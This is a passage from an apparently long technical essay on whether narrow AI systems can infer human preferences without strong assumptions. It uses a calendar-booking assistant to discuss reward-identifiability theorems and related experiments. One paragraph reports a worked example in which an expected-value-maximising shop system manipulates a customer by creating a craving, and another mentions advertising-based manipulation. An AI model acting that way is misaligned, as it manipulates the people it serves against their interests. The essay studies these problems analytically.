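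The set of possible values doesn't have to be large. The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes an example with two states and two reward functions, where one function gives reward only in the first state and the other only in the second. No policy can do better in the worst case than alternating between the states, which loses half of the attainable value whichever reward function is correct. A calendar assistant could do the same by booking mornings one week and afternoons the next.

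Nobody would want an assistant that flips a coin when the user has picked 14:00 every time. The user would be baffled, because she assumes that people tend to pick what they like. That assumption is normative, though mild, and it is enough for the assistant to infer that she prefers 14:00.

### When the system can influence the choice

A small domain becomes harder to interpret if something outside the person can change what they do. Armstrong illustrates this with a toy agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and shuts down after a fixed number of turns. Even though this is the agent's entire program, there are at least three plausible accounts of what it wants. It may want to press the first button, in which case the switch overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery would. It may want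 to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from something like a tiresome social obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing.

The same question can arise for a calendar assistant. Suppose the user picks 14:00 until the assistant sends her an article about the benefits of early starts, and picks 9:00 from then on. The article may have corrected a mistake, manipulated her or changed her taste, and her bookings would be the same in all three cases. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from the sales that they really like the products. Their example also involves a very immediate preference, wanting to buy something one has just seen advertised.

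They also show that a system that is slightly uncertain about which account is right can have a reason to interfere, even if the person is fully rational. Suppose a shop's system assigns a 99% probability to the view that the wants it creates in a customer don't count. If it leaves her alone, she gets a value of 10 by her own standards. If it gives her an easily satisfied craving, she gets a value of 100 if created wants count and 9.5 if they don't. Interfering has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, so a system that maximises expected value will interfere.

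### Copying needs no reward function

The calendar assistant's natural choice is to book 14:00, because that is what the user does. An assistant that copies her doesn't need to know which row of the table is true. The theorem assumes the learner has her complete policy, and copying requires nothing else, so the theorem doesn't apply to imitation. Shah counts imitation as a form of narrow value learning, so the formal claim is correct for that part of it.

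Imitation doesn't require inferring a reward function, but it can still have high regret. If the user is a minimiser, a perfect copy of her has a regret of 2, as she does. A real system also sees only some of what a person does and has to predict the rest. That is an ordinary machine learning problem, in which wrong predictions eventually show up as errors, whereas no future booking will reveal that the assistant has settled on the wrong row of the table.

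Shah points out in *What is ambitious value learning?* that much work on inverse reinforcement learning also aims at imitation, which at best matches human performance. Such a system infers a reward function and then works out a policy from it. If it uses the same planner for both steps, the wrong pair does no harm. For example, a system that adopts the second row infers that the user wants 9:00, passes that reward to a minimiser and books 14:00. Harm arises when the system keeps the inferred reward function but replaces the planner with a better one. If the same system passes its reward to a maximiser, to correct the user's supposed mistake, it books 9:00.

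So how much the ambiguity matters depends on what the system does with the reward function. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) builds a general framework on this idea, taking the set of reward functions that fit the evidence and measuring how much the uncertainty reduces performance in a given application. In the two-slot case, a system that only predicts the user's bookings performs just as well despite the ambiguity, while one that must pick the best slot for her can't guarantee a regret below 1. The paper proposes choosing whatever does best under the worst reward function in the set. If we measure performance by regret, that method gives the coin flip again. It becomes useful only when evidence and assumptions together have already ruled out some of the reward functions.

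### Doing better than the person

People often want a machine to do something better than they can, so copying their behavior isn't enough. Christiano isolates what else the machine would need by assuming away all the practical obstacles. The system has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it wide open.

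His explanation is that greater accuracy no longer makes a model better, as it does in most of machine learning. A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces everything they do, including their mistakes, so it only imitates them. To improve on the person, the system needs a model of their mistakes to determine which parts of their behaviour to discard. We can't use predictive accuracy to check whether that model is right, because the minimiser and the maximiser in the table both predict the user's bookings perfectly.

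The error models in use when Christiano wrote were very simple. Some added random noise to observations of an expert's actions, and in others people chose at random with a bias towards better actions. He doubts that listing the ways people fall short of rationally pursuing fixed goals would be any easier than completely modelling their behaviour. It may not even be clear what a person without imperfections would do. He thinks the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone hopes to find.

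Christiano thinks the problem is solvable in narrow domains such as driving, though probably not in designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. This doesn't conflict with Theorem 1, because he assumes that drivers act more or less rationally. The theorem shows that we need some assumption about the planner, and a small domain doesn't guarantee that people in it act rationally. Christiano himself says that even a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe would leave us with a very tough problem. The two-slot case is smaller still, and we can't solve it without assuming something about how the user chooses.

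Asking people for their verdicts, which Shah's account of narrow learning allows, still requires an assumption about when they are right. In *ambitious vs narrow value learning*, Christiano wants narrow systems to make the kinds of improvements that people would reliably consider improvements. Suppose the assistant notices that its user is always late for her 14:00 meeting and proposes 14:30 instead. Her decision to accept or reject the proposal is again a choice between two actions, and taking it at face value assumes that she may be wrong when she books but is right when she judges. Shah makes a similar point about a proposal to rely on what people say about how they want their lives to go. He considers it better than most models of human mistakes, but says it is still an assumption that could be wrong. For example, people might say they want freedom from manipulation when they would have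 been better off letting an AI argue with them about what they care about.

### What a small domain does change

Narrowing the domain doesn't affect the proof, but it can limit the damage. A system with no normative assumptions can't guarantee less than half of the worst regret possible in the domain, and the scale from −1 to 1 doesn't show how much harm that is. The full range might represent a dull morning for a meeting or thousands of evictions for a city's housing policy, so half of the worst regret is easy to accept for the meeting but not for the housing policy.

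This limit means little unless the consequences stay inside the domain. A domain can have only two actions and still have serious consequences, as when a doctor decides whether to operate. Even moving the meeting to 9:00 could do serious harm if it made the user miss a hospital appointment that the assistant didn't know about. Small losses also add up. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the largest possible regret can grow with the number of steps, so an assistant that books a thousand meetings can lose a thousand times as much as one that books one. Losses can add up in the same way when a system makes one small decision for each of a million people.

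A small domain also leaves fewer explanations to rule out. With two slots, the user can prefer one, prefer the other or be indifferent, so one assumption about how she chooses may be enough. With ten slots there are more than 3.6 million rankings, even without ties. A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that a few obvious constraints would eliminate most of the harmful reward functions. Armstrong agreed that any particular one is easy to rule out, but replied that so many would remain that finding the right one would take a huge amount of added information. His reply applies much less strongly to a calendar than to everything a person values. Narrowing the domain can therefore reduce the number of normative assumptions a system needs, but not to zero unless the system only imitates.

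### Theorems that do depend on breadth

Some other impossibility results about human values do become weaker as the domain shrinks, and it is easy to confuse them with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. One concerns how much communication it takes for people and AI systems to agree. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, a paper from the AAAI conference, considers N agents, some human and some artificial, and M tasks. Each task has an objective that gives every possible state a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in, and send each other messages until their estimates of the expected score differ by at most ε, with high probability. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they must exchange at least

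Ω(M N² log(1/ε))

bits, where Ω means "at least some constant times".

The bound grows in proportion to the number of objectives and the square of the number of agents. With one user, one assistant, one objective and an ε of 1/8, the expression equals 1 × 4 × 3 = 12, using base-2 logarithms. With five objectives and a hundred agents, it equals 150,000, which is 12,500 times as large. Only the ratio is meaningful, because the constant is unknown. Greater precision increases the bound comparatively little. Halving ε from 1/8 to 1/16 raises the first figure from 12 to 16.

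Nayebi makes the agents' task easier by assuming that they reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power, and send honest messages that always arrive intact. Unlike many earlier results, Nayebi's doesn't require the agents to start with the same beliefs. The bound is a worst-case result, so some objectives and starting beliefs reach it, but an easy problem may fall far below it. Nayebi concludes that developers should agree on a short list of objectives and not try to encode all human values, in effect advising them to stay narrow.

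Counting objectives and agents doesn't capture every kind of breadth, however. For a class of protocols in which each message changes beliefs only gradually, Nayebi proves a stricter bound:

Ω(M N² [Dν + log(1/ε)])

Here D is the number of states in the smallest task and ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. Another result shows that, even with a single task and two agents, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with D if the agents have to learn about each other's beliefs by sampling and those beliefs differ only over something extremely rare. With 20 states, e²⁰ is about 485 million. Nayebi maps the framework onto chatbot training using only five objectives (helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy), but the states are all the contexts in which the chatbot might have to answer. By this measure, a chatbot trained on ratings has a narrow set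 of objectives but an extremely broad set of states.

Nayebi's theorems and Theorem 1 are about different obstacles. Nayebi takes the objectives as given and asks how much communication is needed to agree on how well they are met. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already has a person's complete policy and show that it still can't identify the objective. In the two-slot case, agreement takes almost no communication, but the objective is still ambiguous.

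A third type of theorem would be a problem even if we knew people's values perfectly. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* starts from results in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One result, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, roughly concerns changes to a small, very happy population. Making everyone in it happier while adding many people whose lives are just worth living doesn't seem to make things worse. Sharing welfare equally afterwards doesn't seem to either, even if everyone ends up only slightly better off than the newcomers were. But most people would also say that the small, happy population was better than a huge one in which every life is barely worth living. These judgements form a cycle, so no objective that ranks all the outcomes can respect them all.

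Eckersley proposes making systems uncertain about their objectives, but this has limits. Any complete ranking must violate at least one principle in the circle, so the probabilities of violating each principle must add up to at least 1. If the circle has four principles, at least one must have a 25% or greater chance of being violated.

Eckersley argues that the same tensions arise in limited systems as in systems with power over whole populations, though the stakes are lower. He calls the opposing view "small-scale evasion" and rejects it because the tensions are already present in software that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests, or that assesses the risk posed by criminal defendants. The UK's National Health Service values treatments by the years of life they add, weighted by quality, and Eckersley argues that the theorems apply to this measure and to any AI system that uses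 it.

That seems too strong for some of these systems. The circle causes trouble only if the system has to make every comparison in it. Software that divides scanner time among patients already on a waiting list may never have to compare populations of different sizes, so it could rank its options consistently. Software that divides a budget between fertility treatment and hip replacements affects how many people will exist, so it is much more likely to face the problem. Both are limited medical systems, but they differ in which outcomes they have to compare. Learning the objective from doctors wouldn't remove the difficulty, because doctors who accept all of the principles could make circular choices too.

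## Which assumptions are enough to learn an immediate preference?

Theorem 1 applies even to a choice between two meeting slots, so a calendar assistant has to assume something about its user before it can infer what she wants. The practical claim about narrow learning is that this assumption can be weak and easy to defend. The claim holds up well for small, repeated choices, although how much the assistant has to assume depends on what it will do with the inferred preference.

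### Assuming only a sign

Suppose the user picks 14:00 in nine bookings out of ten. For simplicity, suppose also that the reward for 14:00 is either 2 higher or 2 lower than the reward for 9:00, and that her rationality parameter β is either +1 or −1. She usually picks the slot she likes more if β is +1 and the slot she likes less if β is −1.

If the assistant takes β = +1 for granted, ten bookings are plenty. A gap of +2 gives her an 88.1% chance of picking 14:00 each time, and a gap of −2 gives her an 11.9% chance. The odds in favour of +2 are therefore

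(0.881⁹ × 0.119) / (0.119⁹ × 0.881) = (0.881 / 0.119)⁸ = exp(16)

or about 8.9 million to one. The single 9:00 booking cancels one of the nine others, and each of the remaining eight multiplies the odds by exp(2), which is about 7.4.

Now suppose the assistant isn't sure that β is positive. It gives +1 a probability of q and −1 a probability of 1 − q, and starts with even odds on the gap. As before, a preference for 14:00 with β at +1 predicts the same bookings as a preference for 9:00 with β at −1, so no booking can change the odds between them. After the ten bookings, the probability that she prefers 14:00 is

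(q × exp(16) + (1 − q)) / (exp(16) + 1)

which differs from q by less than one part in eight million. If q is 0.99, the assistant starts at 50%, reaches 87% after one booking for 14:00, and is at 99% after all ten. After ten thousand bookings in the same proportions it would still be at 99%. The bookings show which slot she tends to pick, and q is the assistant's confidence that people tend to pick what they want.

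Always booking 14:00 has a 1% chance of a regret of 2, so the expected regret is only 0.02. Without any assumption, the lowest expected regret the assistant could guarantee was 1, by flipping a coin. The worst case is still a regret of 2, but the assistant now has a reason to think it unlikely.

The assistant can also rely on a weaker assumption than the one used in the calculation. It doesn't need to know how reliable the user is, only that β is positive. Whether β is 0.3 or 3, the slot she picks more often is the one she prefers.

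### When is a positive sign a safe bet?

We can't get the value of q from the bookings, but for a meeting slot there are good reasons to put it close to 1. The choice is simple, so the user has few ways to get it wrong. To want mornings and keep booking afternoons, she would have to misread the calendar or be badly wrong about what afternoons are like. She also learns what they are like quickly, because she attends each meeting a few days after booking it, so she would have to keep a false belief about afternoons through dozens of them.

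Letting her move a meeting with one click also helps, because it makes a wrong guess less harmful. If she does want mornings and says so, the wrong guess affects only one meeting. This doesn't raise q, since moving a meeting is another choice the assistant has to interpret.

These conditions don't always occur together. Someone who chooses a pension gets no useful feedback for decades. A smoker gets feedback within seconds, but about the pleasure, not the effect on their lungs. An annotator who compares two answers about a drug dose has a simple choice, but normally never learns which answer was right. So a domain can be as small as the two slots and still give us much less reason to put q near 1.

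The assistant could also try to learn the sign of β from a different choice. Suppose it is certain that avoiding a clash between two meetings is worth 2 to the user, and she avoids clashes nine times out of ten. Because the assistant already knows this value, it can infer β from her choices, and the data favour β = +1 by 8.9 million to one. If she chooses slots in the same way as she avoids clashes, the assistant can use that sign for the slots as well. This replaces the assumption about β with two others that many people would find easier to accept, that she dislikes clashes and that she makes both kinds of choice in the same way.

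### Learning the biases along with the reward

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried a large version of this idea. They had a neural network learn the planner from behaviour instead of choosing a theory of human error in advance. Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, which is the planning fallacy. But the behaviour also fits someone who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later, and a model that treats errors only as random noise can't distinguish these explanations.

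They tested this on simulated demonstrators in a 14 by 14 grid with walls and seven squares with positive or negative rewards. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. There were six types of demonstrator. One planned perfectly, and the other five each had a bias. The myopic one saw only nearby rewards. The overconfident one underestimated the chance of slipping, and the underconfident one took long detours to avoid it. The last two valued the near future too highly, like a person who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but takes the $100 once the 30 days are up. One of these took a route to a large reward that passed a small one, and gave in to the temptation to take the small one. The other foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route around it. Each type also had a noisy version, for a total of twelve demonstrators.

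The network took a map and a reward function and produced a policy. Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. They point out that this isn't enough, because an agent that minimises the reverse of its apparent reward can also do so the same way everywhere. So they tried adding one of two further assumptions.

One assumption was that the demonstrator is close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate 7,000 simulated policies of a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's real behaviour. The other assumption was that we know what the demonstrator wants in some tasks. They gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, had it learn the planner from those, froze the planner, and inferred the rewards in the remaining 1,000.

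They scored each method by planning perfectly for the inferred reward and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this earned. They also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's next move after the walls had changed:

| What the learner assumes about the demonstrator | Share of maximum reward, average of all twelve | Moves predicted correctly, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|
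| Always optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Close to optimal, with room to adjust | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| True rewards known in 7,000 tasks | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Only that the planner stays the same | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row illustrates Theorem 1 experimentally. The method with the fewest assumptions predicted behaviour best for all twelve demonstrators, yet the reward functions it inferred were almost worthless. Choosing a method by predictive accuracy would have meant choosing the worst one, apart from a variant of it that trained the planner and the rewards in turns and did slightly worse, at −3.9%. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said that optimising a random reward function should also give a result near zero, because the rewards in these grids were roughly symmetric around zero.

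The other results in the table are more encouraging for narrow learning. Assuming that the demonstrator is "close to optimal" was enough, as a starting point, to rule out the reversed explanations and recover most of the reward. This assumption is loose, and Shah and colleagues consider it correct for most of the demonstrators they tested. A bias toward simplicity may also have helped. Shah told Filan that he couldn't formally define "planning in the same way", because a single planner could contain a separate rule for every environment. In practice he used one network for all the environments and relied on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. So Occam's razor can be useful once another assumption has ruled out the reversed explanations.

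These numbers may not carry over to real people, because the demonstrators were programs with biases that the experimenters had chosen, and real people may have different biases in different tasks. The network was also an imperfect planner. An exact planner in its place recovered 98.1% of the reward from a perfect demonstrator, compared with 86.9% for the network that had learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that practical systems will need something between pure learning from data and a fixed list of biases.

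Knowing someone's true rewards in thousands of tasks sounds unrealistic, but Filan mentioned a partial solution from experimental economics, which is to pay people in lottery tickets. If a person wants to win at all, two tickets are exactly twice as good as one, because they double the chance of winning. The experimenter then knows the reward up to its scale without knowing how much the person values money.

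Shah also told Filan he had come to think that a model of a human must give every action a reasonable probability, and better actions a higher probability than worse ones. This extends the assumption of a positive β from two slots to any number of actions.

### Watching someone who is still learning

A user who has just changed jobs may not know which slot suits her. If she tries a few mornings before settling on afternoons, her early bookings are poor evidence of what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies how much an observer can infer from someone like this. In the basic version of the problem, the person picks an action in each of T rounds and sees her reward, a number between 0 and 1. The observer sees only her actions and must state a reward function in every round.

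The paper first assumes that she is a no-regret learner. Her regret is the difference between what she would have earned by taking the best single action every time and what she did earn:

max Σ R(a) − Σ R(aₜ) ≤ f(T)

Here R is her true reward function, aₜ is the action she takes in round t, the sums run over all T rounds, and the maximum is over every fixed action a. "No-regret" means that f(T) grows more slowly than T, so her average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If f(T) is √T, for example, she loses at most 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

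The observer can do almost as well as she does. If we take the best action under the observer's current reward function in each round, some method keeps the total loss of true reward to at most 1 + f(T). With several states, the bound is the number of states plus f(T).

In the first round, the observer guesses. After that, it assigns a reward of 1 to her last action and 0 to every other action, so the best action under this reward function is to repeat her last one. The observer loses at most 1 in the first round, and in each later round it loses exactly what she lost in the round before, so its total loss can't exceed 1 + f(T). With several states, the observer copies what she last did in each state.

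So the method imitates her with a delay of one round. It produces nearly the same reward function as the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair. That function is a very poor account of what she wants, since it implies that she is indifferent between all the other slots, but it works very well as a guide to action because she is heading for the best slot and the observer only has to follow her.

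The observer can't recover her reward function, however long it watches. Suppose she books 14:00 every time. She may get a reward of 1 from 14:00 and 0 from 9:00, or ½ from both, and she has no regret in either case. As points on a plane, (1, 0) and (½, ½), the two reward functions are about 0.71 apart, so any guess must be at least about 0.354 away from one of them. If that one is true, the total error after 1,000 rounds is at least about 354, and this minimum grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper also proves the same kind of result for two other measures of error, the largest mistake about any single action and the difference between the noisy policies that the true and inferred rewards would produce.

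A user who sometimes books the slot she likes less is more informative. The paper also studies a Boltzmann-rational learner, whose estimates of her own rewards approach the truth over time. Because she never stops taking any action, the observer can infer the gaps between her rewards from how often she takes each one. If 90% of her bookings are for 14:00 and β is 1, the gap in reward between the two slots is ln 9, or about 2.2. If her own errors shrink fast enough, the observer's average error also falls towards zero, and the observer recovers all the rewards up to a constant. But the calculation divides by β, so the observer has to know β already. The paper allows only values of β that are zero or more, so the sign is again an assumption.

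The no-regret condition is also normative. It measures her losses by her true reward function, so calling her a no-regret learner means claiming that she ends up doing nearly what is best for her. No record of her actions could establish that, but it is plausible for someone who books a meeting every day and sits through each one. Assuming this also requires less than assuming she was right from the start, which helps when a system starts learning from people before they have settled habits.

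### Predicting a choice without knowing the rewards

Knowing only the best action is enough until that action becomes unavailable. If 14:00 is full, an assistant that has only copied the user can't suggest another time. In discussing its own positive result, the paper on learning agents makes the similar point that we may want a reward function that still leads to good behaviour in a different environment.

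Economists have worked out which questions of this kind can be answered from the data. They call a prediction about changed circumstances a counterfactual. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) treat a counterfactual as identifiable if every reward function that fits the data gives the same prediction, even if the rewards themselves remain ambiguous. As in most of this literature, they assume a known planner, usually the Boltzmann rule applied to long-run reward.

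The assistant can use the data to predict what the user will choose when an option is removed, as long as removing it doesn't change what the other options lead to. Suppose she picks 14:00 in 70% of cases, 9:00 in 20% and 17:00 in 10%. If 14:00 is full, the rule predicts that she will pick 9:00 two times out of three. We don't need to know what any of the slots is worth to her. Adding an option is harder, because the assistant can predict how she would respond to a new 11:00 slot only if the reward for 11:00 is some weighted average of the rewards for the old slots, and the weights have to come from outside the data.

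It also matters how the rewards change. Suppose the user picks 14:00 over 9:00 90% of the time, so the gap between their rewards is 2.2. If a cheaper train makes 9:00 better by exactly 1, the gap falls to 1.2 and she will pick 14:00 about 77% of the time. This holds whether the original rewards were 2.2 and 0 or 12.2 and 10. But if something makes 9:00 10% worse, the prediction depends on the original rewards. If they were 2.2 and 0, the reward for 9:00 stays at 0 and she still picks 14:00 90% of the time. If they were 12.2 and 10, the reward for 9:00 falls to 9, the gap grows to 3.2, and she picks 14:00 96% of the time. We can't tell from her past bookings which prediction is right.

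Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how badly this can go wrong with a simulated firm that decides each year whether to be in a market. Entering costs it 9, staying has a fixed cost of 5.5, and leaving earns it 10 from selling its equipment. An analyst who sees only the firm's decisions can't recover all three numbers, and usually sets one of them to zero. If the analyst sets the sale value to zero, the estimated cost of entry is −0.5, as if the firm were paid to enter. If the analyst sets the fixed cost to zero instead, the estimated cost of entry is 113.5. Both models fit the firm's past decisions perfectly. The table gives the probability that the firm enters the market when demand is low:

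| Model | No subsidy | Subsidy of 0.9 | Subsidy of 10% of the entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 73.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Sale value set to zero | 73.0% | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Fixed cost set to zero | 73.0% | 80.3% | 99.8% |

The wrong models still predict the effect of a subsidy correctly if its amount is known. But if the subsidy is a percentage, one of them predicts that entry falls when it actually rises, because the cost in that model is negative, so taking 10% off it works as a tax.

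Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on American farmers deciding whether to plant crops. An earlier model had set certain costs of leaving land unplanted to zero. They tested that assumption using the prices at which fields were sold, and rejected it. The old and corrected models still predicted the same planting response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted that a fertiliser tax would have opposite effects.

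Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the data determine more counterfactuals when a choice has no effect on the future, as with the two slots, and this helps narrow learning. When choices unfold over time, even a change in how the world responds to actions usually makes the prediction ambiguous, because potential shaping applies again. Watching people under varied conditions can reduce that ambiguity. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues let the system choose the conditions in which it watches an expert. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. But their guarantees assume an expert who is optimal apart from noise of a known size.

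We can also answer some questions about value without knowing the full reward function. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove that under the Boltzmann rule, we can replace each action's reward with the logarithm of the action's probability and still get the correct difference in value between any two policies in the same environment. For the two slots, the logarithms of 0.9 and 0.1 are −0.1 and −2.3. Always booking 14:00 therefore scores −0.1, while choosing by coin flip scores −1.2 on average, a difference of 1.1. Rewards of 2.2 and 0, or of 12.2 and 10, give the same difference. An assistant that only has to compare ways of booking therefore doesn't need to know which rewards are right.

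Data that don't determine an answer may still limit its range. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) derive upper and lower bounds on quantities such as average welfare, and the bounds tighten as the analyst adds mild restrictions. A system could use such bounds to choose between two bookings, and ask the user when the bounds are too wide to decide.

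Theorem 1 still applies to these results, because they all assume that people tend to choose what is better for them. If the user's β were −1, a discount on the morning train would make her book fewer mornings, so the assistant could try to test the sign of β by offering one. If she books more mornings, β is positive if she wants to save money, but negative if she wants to lose it. The test therefore works only if the assistant already knows one thing she wants, which is the known-reward assumption of the gridworld experiment. Here the assistant would have to assume that she would rather pay less for the same train, which is about as safe as a normative assumption can get.

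### Getting only the order right

Reward modelling seems to need even less. A system that writes several answers and shows the user the highest-scoring one uses only the order of the scores. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, a property they call order consistency. Its scores can therefore be any transformation of the true reward that keeps the order. They show that the Bradley-Terry model has this property, as do other approaches, and they propose one that works with ordinary binary classifiers. They compare the methods in more than 12,000 experimental setups with six language models.

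If only the order matters, the assumption about annotators can be weaker than the Boltzmann rule. For any two answers, annotators only need to pick the better one more often than not. Suppose each annotator does so 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of 101 annotators will then be right about 98% of the time. The error rate can differ between pairs of answers, and nobody has to know it. But if annotators pick the better answer only 40% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and adding more annotators makes errors more likely. The method therefore depends on whether annotators are right more or less than half the time, which is again determined by the sign of β.

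The order isn't always enough. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 4, and a reward model scores them 1, 3 and 4, which keeps them in the correct order. A chatbot that gives the worst and best answers equally often has an average true reward of 2.5, so it is better than a chatbot that always gives the middle answer and gets 2. But the chatbot that always gives the middle answer gets the higher average score from the reward model, 3 against 2.5. Training a language model involves trade-offs of this kind, because the developers weigh its average score against the penalty for drift. They therefore need the gaps between rewards to be roughly right as well as the order, and they have to rely on something like the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate those gaps.

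Developers also need to know what annotators are judging. In some versions of RLHF, people compare short clips of behaviour, and the usual model assumes that they prefer the clip with more total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a case in which this seems wrong. In the first clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape is penalised, so the usual model predicts that people will prefer the first clip. Most people would prefer the second, because they consider what happens next.

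Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its behaviour falls short of the best possible. They prove that if people do this, unlimited comparisons reveal a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The usual model can't guarantee this in several situations, including when each clip lasts a single step. In a grid-based driving task, the regret model predicted real people's preferences better than the usual model did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better behaviour. The regret model also makes a normative assumption, that people can recognise good behaviour, which Knox and colleagues expect to be less true where people have less expertise.

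The two models agree about the most immediate preferences. If both clips start in the same situation, chance plays no part, and nothing happens after the clips end, then the clip with more reward also has less regret. A choice between two meeting slots satisfies these conditions if the meeting has no later consequences. A choice between two answers to the same prompt satisfies them only if nothing that matters about either answer happens after the annotator has read it.

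## How much goes wrong when those assumptions are slightly false?

Suppose the calendar user's reward for 14:00 is 2.2 higher than her reward for 9:00. If she were Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1, she would pick 14:00 in 90% of her bookings. But she also has a slight habit of clicking the later slot, so she picks it in 92%. An assistant whose model omits this habit infers a gap of 2.4. The small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred preference here, and the assistant still books the right slot.

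No assumption about how people choose is exactly true, so the practical claim about narrow learning holds only if errors stay small like this. They often do, but some of the most serious exceptions concern single, immediate judgements.

### A tiny quirk with a large effect

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first proves a worst-case result for tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any such task, any assumed model of a person and any set of observations, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible error. The paper measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

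Their example is a single choice with no later consequences, so it also applies to the calendar. Suppose the user can start a meeting at any time from 0 (morning) to 1 (evening). A number θ describes her taste, and is near 0 for people who like early meetings and near 1 for people who like late ones. The assistant sees one booking, at the very end of the day, and infers that θ is near 1.

Now suppose that people who love mornings are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a time within a certain sliver at the end of the day. If the sliver is a millionth of a billionth of the day long, they choose a time in it less than once in a million bookings, so the model describes them almost perfectly. But if the user is one of these people, the assistant has her taste backwards.

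Hong and colleagues don't expect anyone to encounter this person. The quirk has to occur exactly at the observed point and disappear very close to it on either side. A second booking would almost certainly reveal the mistake. With only two slots to choose from, the quirk couldn't be confined to such a narrow range.

### When the error stays small

Their more useful theorem gives a condition under which the error is bounded:

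average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the divergence between the person and the model, averaged over the situations the person encounters, and c measures how sharply the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best-fitting value. The theorem requires c to be greater than zero, a condition called strong log-concavity.

In the two-slot case, θ is the gap in reward. The habit of clicking the later slot gives a D of about 0.0024. If we know the gap lies between −3 and 3, c is about 0.036, so the theorem limits the error to about 0.36, compared with an actual error of 0.24.

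Roughly, the condition means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. This holds for a choice between two slots but can fail when actions lead to further actions. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing someone move up then supports two separate ranges of θ, and a small error in the model could shift the inference from one range to the other.

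A short horizon also helps if the person misjudges what their actions lead to. In that case, the paper's upper bound on D contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This factor is 4 when γ is 0.5 and 2,500 when γ is 0.98. The bound doesn't predict the actual value of D, but it fits the intuition that a misjudgement does less harm when it can affect fewer later steps.

Hong and colleagues then tested the idea in three small gridworld tasks. A simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated this risk, and others undervalued the future. As these biases grew, the inferred value of the goal gradually became less accurate.

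Hong and colleagues also used the game Lunar Lander, where the task was to infer where a pilot was trying to land. The ten people who played tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a model that assumes near-perfect piloting infers the wrong landing site. When the researchers blended that model with a copy of how the ten people flew, the error fell steadily as the share of real behaviour grew. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Lawrence Chan and colleagues had found a similar pattern in experiments with biases from psychology.

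This is good evidence for the practical claim, but the tests were easy. Each had a single number to learn, and the theory assumes that perfect knowledge of the planner would leave only one reward function that fits. The blended model also moved straight towards the truth, but researchers trying to improve a model of people don't know which direction that is.

An earlier experiment shows why that matters. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) used data from 60 people who moved through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points. Some people were only collecting points. Others knew that a learner would watch their route and then act on what it learned, and they often walked back and forth over safe tiles to show that they were safe.

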